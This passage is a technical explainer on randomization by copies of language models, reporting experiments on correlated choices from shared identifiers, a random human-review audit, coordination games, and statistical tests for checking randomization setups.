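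Ezaki and colleagues first tested single copies of six models. When they reasoned, all six used the identifier, although nothing in the prompt told them to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini Flash models mostly treated it as a fraction of the largest possible value and participated if the fraction was below q. With q = 1/3, a model following this rule participates if its identifier begins with 382e (about 0.22) but not if it begins with b482 (about 0.71). GPT-5.4 mini tended to participate when the identifier was divisible by 3, and GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules. Ezaki and colleagues also tested three of the models without reasoning, and neither rule had much effect in those tests.

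They then formed groups of four copies with q = 1/3 and changed only the identifier line. The table shows results for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 64 groups per condition. The last two rows are calculations for comparison.

| Line in the prompt | Sol: participation (%) | Sol: all four alike (%) | Sol: loss | Gemini: participation (%) | Gemini: all four alike (%) | Gemini: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
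| None | 24 | 39 | 0.067 | 0 | 100 | 0.111 |
| Own random identifier | 36 | 13 | 0.041 | 30 | 20 | 0.047 |
| Own random number from 0 to 1 | 33 | 20 | 0.051 | 33 | 20 | 0.051 |
| Own number in the group, 1 to 4 | 57 | 0 | 0.075 | 22 | 31 | 0.043 |
| One random identifier for all four | 36 | 91 | 0.211 | 32 | 88 | 0.192 |
| Own identifier, created in the same millisecond | 95 | 78 | 0.385 | 93 | 73 | 0.368 |
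| *Exact independent draws* | 33 | 21 | 0.056 | 33 | 21 | 0.056 |
| *One exact shared draw* | 33 | 100 | 0.222 | 33 | 100 | 0.222 |

When the copies shared an identifier, they participated about as often as with private identifiers, but they nearly always acted alike. Measuring only the participation rate would not have revealed this. The loss was close to that of four copies using a single shared draw. GPT-6 Luna, which follows its rules less strictly, was affected less, with all four copies acting alike in 33 percent of groups.

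Using different models may not solve the problem. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models the same identifiers, Sol's choices matched the Gemini models' in 91 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for independent choices. But the researchers didn't test groups that mix models.

The identifiers from the same millisecond caused a different error. They follow a common format, UUIDv7, in which the first digits give the time of creation and most of the rest are random. All four identifiers were different, but they were useless as nonces because any UUIDv7 identifier created in September 2026 has a value of about 1/157 of the maximum. This is below the target of 1/3, so almost every copy participated. In a test with single copies, raw UUIDv7 identifiers from three dates and targets between 1/120 and 1/220, Sol participated in 95 percent of cases when the identifier's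 value was below the target and in 0.5 percent when it was above.

Numbering the copies 1 to 4 also made their choices predictable. Sol participated in 92 percent of groups as copy 1, in 2 percent as copy 2, in 100 percent as copy 3 and in 34 percent as copy 4. This does little harm in a group with a common goal, because the copies at least do different things, but an opponent would know what copies 2 and 3 would do.

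Gemini never participated without an identifier. In an earlier exploratory test, its reasoning summaries often contained the argument that identical copies with identical prompts make identical choices. The loss is 1/9 if no copy participates and 4/9 if all do, so each copy stayed out. That comparison is correct for copies that can't randomize, but independent draws would have halved the loss to 0.056.

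### Telling copies to choose independently

Ezaki and colleagues also told each copy to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the other agents. This weakened the correlation between copies but didn't give them a source of randomness. With a shared identifier, all four copies still acted alike in 61 percent of Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's, compared with the 18 and 40 percent expected from independent choices at the observed rates. Without any identifier, Sol participated in only 3 percent of cases and Gemini in none.

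The identifier's name also affected the results. When the shared identifier was called record_id instead of agent_id, Sol's copies acted alike in 59 percent of groups, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When each copy saw both its own agent_id and a shared record_id, it mainly used the agent_id, and the loss stayed near that of groups with private identifiers. A developer can't count on this, because the models weren't told which field to use and another prompt could lead them to choose the shared one.

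Ordinary text can affect the choice as well. In tests without identifiers, Sol's participation depended on features of a Japanese subject line, such as whether the number of characters was divisible by three. In the first follow-up test, Sol's participation rate was 43 percentage points higher for lines with either of two such features than for lines with neither. The features made no difference in English. Copies that handle the same document might therefore make correlated choices even if the prompt contains no identifier.

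Giving each copy a private random number removed the problem in this task. In all 768 answers from the three models tested, the copy participated exactly when its number was below 1/3, although the prompt only called the number "random_seed" and didn't explain how to use it.

### An audit with one copy per request

A second task did ask for random choices. Each copy handled one customer request under a company policy of sending about 1 percent of requests, selected at random, to human review. When the prompt had no identifier or random number, none of the four models tested selected any request in 384 answers.

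With ordinary random identifiers, Sol came close to the right rate, selecting 17 of 1,008 requests (1.7 percent) in one run. All 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1 percent of possible values. The copies had different identifiers, so their choices were close to independent of one another, but anyone who could see or choose the identifiers could predict the choices. A customer who knew the rule could avoid review by submitting a request with a high identifier. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use any field of the request, all four stopped selecting requests.

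The four models did much better when each prompt contained its own random draw. Each followed the draw in 1,004 to 1,008 of 1,008 answers, and all four selected the six requests with draws below 0.01. Gemini also selected four requests with draws above 0.99. Six requests are too few to show how reliably the models handle rare events. Ezaki and colleagues recommend that trusted code generate a fresh draw for each decision.

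Their results may depend on the prompt and the model version. They ran each study once, mostly with a single wording, and 21 of their 89 advance predictions failed. The correlation from a shared agent_id is better supported, because it appeared again at about the same size in a later run.

### Copies that need to do different things

In some tasks, copies of a model do badly if they choose the same action. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer open questions such as naming a city. One version asked for any valid answer, one rewarded matching another player's answer, and one rewarded differing from it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

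| Players | Any valid answer (%) | Matching pays (%) | Differing pays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

The models responded to the rewards, but copies rewarded for differing still gave the same answer in more than a quarter of cases. Copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93 percent of the time, because the model hardly varied its answers.

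Agreement like this doesn't mean that copies share a draw. The model calls in this experiment had no common context, and two independent copies agree often if one answer is much likelier than the rest. If both give answer k with probability p(k), they agree with probability

Σ p(k)².

For a 70/30 choice that is 0.58. Agreement points to a shared draw only if it is higher than this formula gives.

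Telling models that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on average, although models without reasoning got better at giving different answers. Using the highest temperature didn't lower agreement by a statistically significant amount. Having each copy list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random worked better, cutting agreement to 12 percent.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also told models that the other players were running the same model. In games that reward players for choosing different actions from each other, several small open-weight models did much worse than equilibrium play, while the two commercial models did better. The scores came from probabilities the models stated, not from actual choices. The low-scoring copies must have put most of their probability on the same action, so a better random-number generator wouldn't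 have helped them.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly compete for a limited resource. The agents overloaded it in 53.8 percent of rounds with smaller models and 72.5 percent with larger ones. Independent draws would overload it in 25.9 percent of rounds with three agents and one unit, or 31.25 percent with four agents and two units. Correlated choices may explain part of the excess, since the agents saw the same record of past rounds, but agents that request the resource too often would also overload it. Differences between the runs also make the effect of model size uncertain.

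### Why independent draws are not always enough

Independent draws don't guarantee that copies will differ. If two copies choose among K targets with the same probabilities, they collide with probability at least 1/K. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, use this to calculate how well two copies can divide eight targets without communicating. A copy gets a target only if the other copy chooses a different one. Even with uniform draws at every step, the chance that they finish in four steps without colliding is

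7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

In one set of experiments, two copies of Qwen3.5 had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. At temperature 0 they never finished, because they kept choosing the same ball. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help at that temperature, since the labels alone don't determine which copy should take which ball.

Across three versions of this task at temperature 0.7, copies with the two labels and an ordinary reasoning prompt succeeded in 40.7 percent of episodes. They succeeded in 99.3 percent when prompted to work out from the scene whether to split up and then use their labels to divide the work. In this task, the copies needed an agreed division of labour more than better randomness.

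Random numbers can also create such a division if the copies can share them. In Patil and colleagues' method, each agent draws a number and sends it to the others, and the order of the numbers gives the agents different roles. In a game that rewards two agents only for choosing different actions, this method succeeded every time, while deterministic methods succeeded about half the time. The agents were small networks trained for the task, so the result doesn't show that language models would use the numbers as effectively.

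The software surrounding copies of a language model can shuffle the targets once and give each copy a different one. Each copy is then equally likely to get any target, but the draws are not independent, because no two copies can get the same one.

### Conditions for independence

The table lists what each technique needs for independent draws, assuming that the model follows the result.

| Technique | Source of randomness | Condition for independence | Typical way it fails |
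|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a random choice | Token sampler | The sampler uses separate random numbers for each copy | Every copy gives the likeliest answer, so the draws may be independent but have the wrong probabilities |
| Random-number tool | Generator in the surrounding software | The copies take successive numbers from one generator, or each has its own unpredictable seed | A new generator starts from the same seed for every copy |
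| Code that uses operating-system randomness | Operating system | No two machines have the same generator state | Clones of one snapshot draw before fresh randomness arrives |
| Code seeded from the clock | Time of the call | Every copy has a different seed, and the seeds give unrelated numbers | Copies that start together get the same seed |
| Supplied number or nonce | Surrounding software | Each copy receives its own unpredictable value | One prompt goes to every copy, or a timestamp or counter replaces the random value |
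| Keyed hash | Secret key, combined with identifiers | The hashed message includes an identifier for the copy | The message identifies only the decision |
| Self-written string | Token sampler | The sampler uses separate random numbers for each copy | The copies run at temperature 0, or with the same prompt and seed |
| Trained distribution | Token sampler | The sampler uses separate random numbers for each copy | The copies run at temperature 0, or with the same seed even if their prompts differ |
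| Software that draws from stated probabilities | Operating system or the software's own generator | The software makes a new draw for each copy | The software uses one result for all the copies |

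## Testing a randomization setup

A test has to cover the whole setup as it will run, because changing the model, the prompt, the decoding settings or the surrounding software can change the result. It makes sense to measure frequencies before measuring how often copies agree, because wrong frequencies also change the rate of agreement.

### Frequencies over many fresh calls

Testing a randomization setup means sending the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and counting how often each action comes up. The count should include malformed replies, because dropping them can hide a bias.

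An exact binomial test works for a setup with two actions. Its p-value is the chance that a perfect setup would produce a count at least as unlikely as the observed one. If the target probability of action A is 0.7, a perfect setup averages 140 As in 200 calls. A count of 150 has a p-value of about 0.14, which is unremarkable, while a count of 160 has a p-value of about 0.002, which is strong evidence of a fault. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(160, 200, 0.7).pvalue` computes the p-value for a count of 160.

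With three or more actions, a chi-square test compares all the counts at once. For each action, calculate

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

and add up the results. Suppose the target is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 1,000 calls give counts of 530, 300 and 170. The sum is 900/500 + 0 + 900/200 = 6.3. With three actions, a perfect setup exceeds 5.99 only 5 percent of the time and 9.21 only 1 percent of the time. These counts therefore fail at a 5 percent threshold and pass at a 1 percent threshold.

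Zhao and colleagues used a 1 percent threshold in their survey. When Kimi K2 wrote all its numbers in one response, it passed on 13 percent of the distributions at a 5 percent threshold and on 33 percent at a 0.5 percent threshold. Because the result depends on the threshold, a tester should report the measured shares and their margins of error along with the pass or fail result.

The number of calls depends on the smallest error that matters. If the guard of the two storerooms misses his 0.7 target by five points, the thief can expect 2.25 or 2.45 a night instead of 2.1, depending on the direction. The method in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve. A simple version of the formula is

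n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the target probability and d is the error to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of catching the error. For a five-point departure from one half, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784 calls.

| Error to detect | Calls for a 0.5 target | Calls for a 0.7 target |
|---|---|---|
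| 10 points | 196 | 165 |
| 5 points | 784 | 659 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 4,116 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 16,464 |

With 200 calls and a 0.7 target, the share of A answers has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A perfect setup will usually land between 64 and 76 percent. A setup that chooses A 75 percent of the time will also land in that range, and so pass the test, about seven times in ten.

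Passing a test with few calls is weak evidence that a setup randomizes correctly. With a random-number tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose Top in 55 percent of 360 replies in one version of the matching-pennies game, where the equilibrium is 50 percent. Foster's test did not reject equilibrium play, but the same share would have clearly failed with 1,440 replies, the number collected from each local model. According to *Assistant One Sample Percent Defective*, from the statistics program Minitab, a test that finds no difference has sufficient power only if it had at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference that matters. Reaching that chance for a five-point departure from 50 percent takes about 1,050 calls.

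Running many tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. On the 1 percent target, Haiku chose the rare letter 4 times in 120, which has a p-value of about 0.03. But that experiment tested six models on nine targets, and about two of those 54 tests would give a result this extreme by chance even if every model randomized perfectly. Holm's method, which Foster applied to the game, corrects for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. The correction also makes real errors harder to detect. With 1,440 replies and six tests, the chance of detecting a five-point departure falls from about 97 percent to 88 percent.

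Testing rare actions requires a minimum number of calls. If an action should be chosen 1 percent of the time, even a perfect setup has about a 5 percent chance of never choosing it in 300 calls.

### Prompt variants

A setup can choose an option at the right overall rate and still be predictable from the wording of the prompt. When Foster told Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose a named letter with probability one half, without a tool, it chose that letter in 51 percent of 120 replies. A binomial test on the total would not detect a problem. But the share was 35 percent when the prompt listed the named letter first and 67 percent when it listed that letter second. In both cases, Gemini chose the letter listed second about two-thirds of the time. A perfect randomizer would produce a gap this large between two sets of 60 replies only about once in 2,000 experiments.

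An action's share of replies, pooled across prompts, can be exactly right even when the model doesn't randomize at all. In the symmetric version of matching pennies, Gemma 4 31B reasoned without a tool and chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Top was listed first in half of the prompts, so the model chose it in exactly 50 percent of replies.

A tester can detect this by writing versions of the prompt that swap the labels and reverse the listing order, then testing each version separately. Two actions and one pair of labels give four versions. With more actions, the tester can move each one through several positions. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick evenly from left, right, up, down and fire, and the models favoured up. When the list began with up and down, the models favoured left and right instead.

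Other details that should make no difference can also affect the choice. In one version of the game, the equilibrium is the same whether the base prize is $10, $100 or $1,000. When Gemma played Column and answered with only a letter, it chose Left 21 percent of the time at $10, 40 percent at $100 and 25 percent at $1,000.

Splitting the calls makes each count less precise. If 784 calls are spread over 12 versions, each version gets about 65, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way. A chi-square test can check all the versions together by comparing each version's counts with those expected from the pooled share. Foster ran this test on 36 sets of bare-letter answers from the game, and the 12 versions differed significantly in 35 of them.

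### Order in time

A sequence of actions can have the correct frequencies and still alternate, cycle or follow a quota, so the next step is to examine the actions in the order they occurred. This is especially important if the model sees its earlier choices, if successive decisions share a generator or counter, or if one response contains several choices.

The first test is to count switches, the places where an action differs from the one before. If two actions have probabilities p and 1 − p, independent draws switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.42 for 0.7/0.3. Over 400 decisions at 0.7/0.3, a correct setup averages about 168 switches and will usually have between 146 and 189. A guard who repeatedly watches A for seven nights and then B for three switches only about 80 times. Models that see their earlier choices often switch too much instead.

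A run is an unbroken stretch of one action, so the number of runs is always one more than the number of switches. Long runs alone are not a fault, because correct draws often contain them. When A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, 400 correct draws contain a run of at least 11 As about nine times in ten.

Dividing the sequence into blocks and comparing their totals also helps. The totals will be too even if the model fills a quota and too uneven if it sticks to one action. When Nemotron could see its earlier choices and had a target of one half, it chose the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of its 48 sequences of ten. A fair coin would land heads that often in two or three of the 48.

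Counting switches can miss longer patterns. Autocorrelation, the correlation between choices a fixed number of steps apart, can reveal them. With 400 independent draws, about 95 percent of these correlations should be within 0.1 of zero. Gu and colleagues calculated them for random digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a different pattern for each way of asking:

- When the model wrote many digits in one response, the sequence sometimes repeated every ten values.
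- When each prompt showed only the previous digit, the model tended to jump back and forth between low digits (1 and 2) and 7.
- When each prompt showed all the earlier digits, the frequencies were reasonably accurate, but the model tended to move away from its latest digit.

If one response contains two choices, the test should also count how often each combination occurs. Zhao and colleagues had three models write 1,000 pairs of numbers in one response, with a target correlation of 0.5. For all three, the second numbers passed a test on their own but failed when the researchers looked only at pairs whose first number was positive. If a model chooses a guard's room and starting time independently, each with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the four combinations should occur 49, 21, 21 and 9 percent of the time.

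### Pairs of copies at the same moment

Each copy can pass the earlier tests even if all the copies act alike. To check for this, a tester can start two copies at the same moment, with the prompts, machines and settings of the real deployment, and record whether they agree. The timing matters because copies that start together may get the same clock seed. The tester should repeat this with new pairs and use each action in only one pair.

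For a 0.7/0.3 target, independent copies agree 58 percent of the time. With 400 pairs, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, so a correct setup will usually show between 53 and 63 percent agreement.

Higher agreement can come from wrong frequencies or from linked draws. To tell them apart, calculate the expected agreement from the shares the copies actually produced. If they choose A with shares a and b, independent copies agree with probability

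a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

In one version of Foster's game with the tool, pairs of Gemini replies as Column agreed 93 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent under equilibrium play. Gemini chose Left in only 3.6 percent of those replies, and two independent players who chose Left that often would also agree 93 percent of the time. The extra agreement came from Gemini choosing Left at the wrong rate, with no sign that the replies shared a random draw.

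If the copies also agree more often than the observed shares predict, their draws are probably linked, for example by a common seed, identifier or cached reply. If a fraction s of the pairs share a draw and the rest are independent, then with observed shares of 0.7 and 0.3, pairs agree with probability 0.58 + 0.42s. Agreement of 68 percent would therefore mean that about a quarter of the pairs share a draw.

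Agreement below the prediction also means that the copies are not independent. Suppose the software shuffles ten tickets, seven for A and three for B, and deals one to each of ten copies. Each copy has a 70% chance of getting A, as intended, but two copies agree with probability (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/90 ≈ 0.53, instead of the 0.58 expected from independent copies, because each ticket dealt changes what is left for the others. Copies that divide the work by role will also agree less often, which may be what the developer wants.

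A test with 400 pairs can miss occasional sharing. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting an excess of about seven percentage points, which occurs when one pair in six shares a draw. Comparing the logged random numbers is far more sensitive. If each number has 48 random bits, the chance of any repeat among 1,000 numbers is about two in a billion, so even one repeat indicates a shared or reused draw.

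### Logged draws and actions

A tester can check every decision by applying the written mapping to the logged number and comparing the result with the action. This takes far fewer calls than a frequency test because each number has one correct action. If 300 decisions contain no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is probably below 1 percent.

If the software supplies the numbers, a tester can choose them instead of drawing them at random. The values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, plus a few close to the cut point, such as 0.699 and 0.701 for a cut point of 0.7, cover the whole range in about a dozen calls. These calls can reveal a reversed comparison or a misplaced cut point that would show up in the frequencies only after hundreds of random draws.

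Mismatches can also cancel out. Suppose 100 draws call for 70 As and 30 Bs, and the model gets three of each wrong. It still answers A 70 times, so a frequency test would not detect the six errors.

The log has to contain the action the software carried out. Foster's audit program checked the recorded letters against the providers' original responses and confirmed that each came from the model's final reply, not from something it wrote earlier.

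The random number generator should be tested separately by restarting the session or container 20 times and comparing the first number from each. If all 20 are the same, the generator has a fixed seed.

### Opponents who know the seed

A setup can pass all these tests and still be completely predictable to an opponent who knows the seed. A generator's output is the same whether or not its seed is secret, so testing the output can't show who knows the seed. The same is true of a hash and its nonce.

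Testers have to trace where the seed or nonce comes from and who can read it, including in logs and error reports. It also helps to give a colleague everything an opponent might have, such as the program, prompt, request identifiers and past moves, and ask them to predict the next choices. If the setup is meant to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, a person who always guesses A is right 70 percent of the time. A clearly higher score shows that the choices are predictable, while a score near 70 percent shows only that this person didn't find a way to predict them.

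### Patterns and their likely faults

| Observed pattern | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the likelier action, with no draws in the log | The model answers without randomizing | Require a draw, or have the software draw from stated probabilities |
| The same number in the log after every restart | A fixed seed | Use the operating system's random numbers |
| Evenly spread numbers, but wrong frequencies that fit the mapping | Wrong cut points or a biased remainder | Correct the mapping and test it with chosen numbers |
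| Actions that don't fit the logged numbers | The model ignores the draw, or the software misreads the answer | Have the software apply the mapping, and check how it reads replies |
| The right pooled share, but different shares for different prompt versions | A preference for a label or position | Supply a random number and retest each version |
| Too many switches, or totals that are too even | The model balances its earlier choices | Remove the earlier choices and make a fresh draw each time |
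| Too few switches, or a repeating cycle | Reused numbers, a cache, or a model that repeats itself | Make a fresh draw each time and turn off the cache |
| Copies agree more than the target predicts, but as often as their observed shares predict | Wrong frequencies | Correct the frequencies, then test the copies again |
| Copies agree more than their observed shares predict | A shared seed, number, identifier or cached reply | Give each copy its own draw |
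| Copies agree less than their observed shares predict | A common quota or a division of roles | Draw separately for each copy, unless the copies are meant to differ |
| Every statistical test passes, but an informed person can predict the actions | A known seed, a public nonce or a leaked log | Use a secret, unpredictable source and restrict access to the log |
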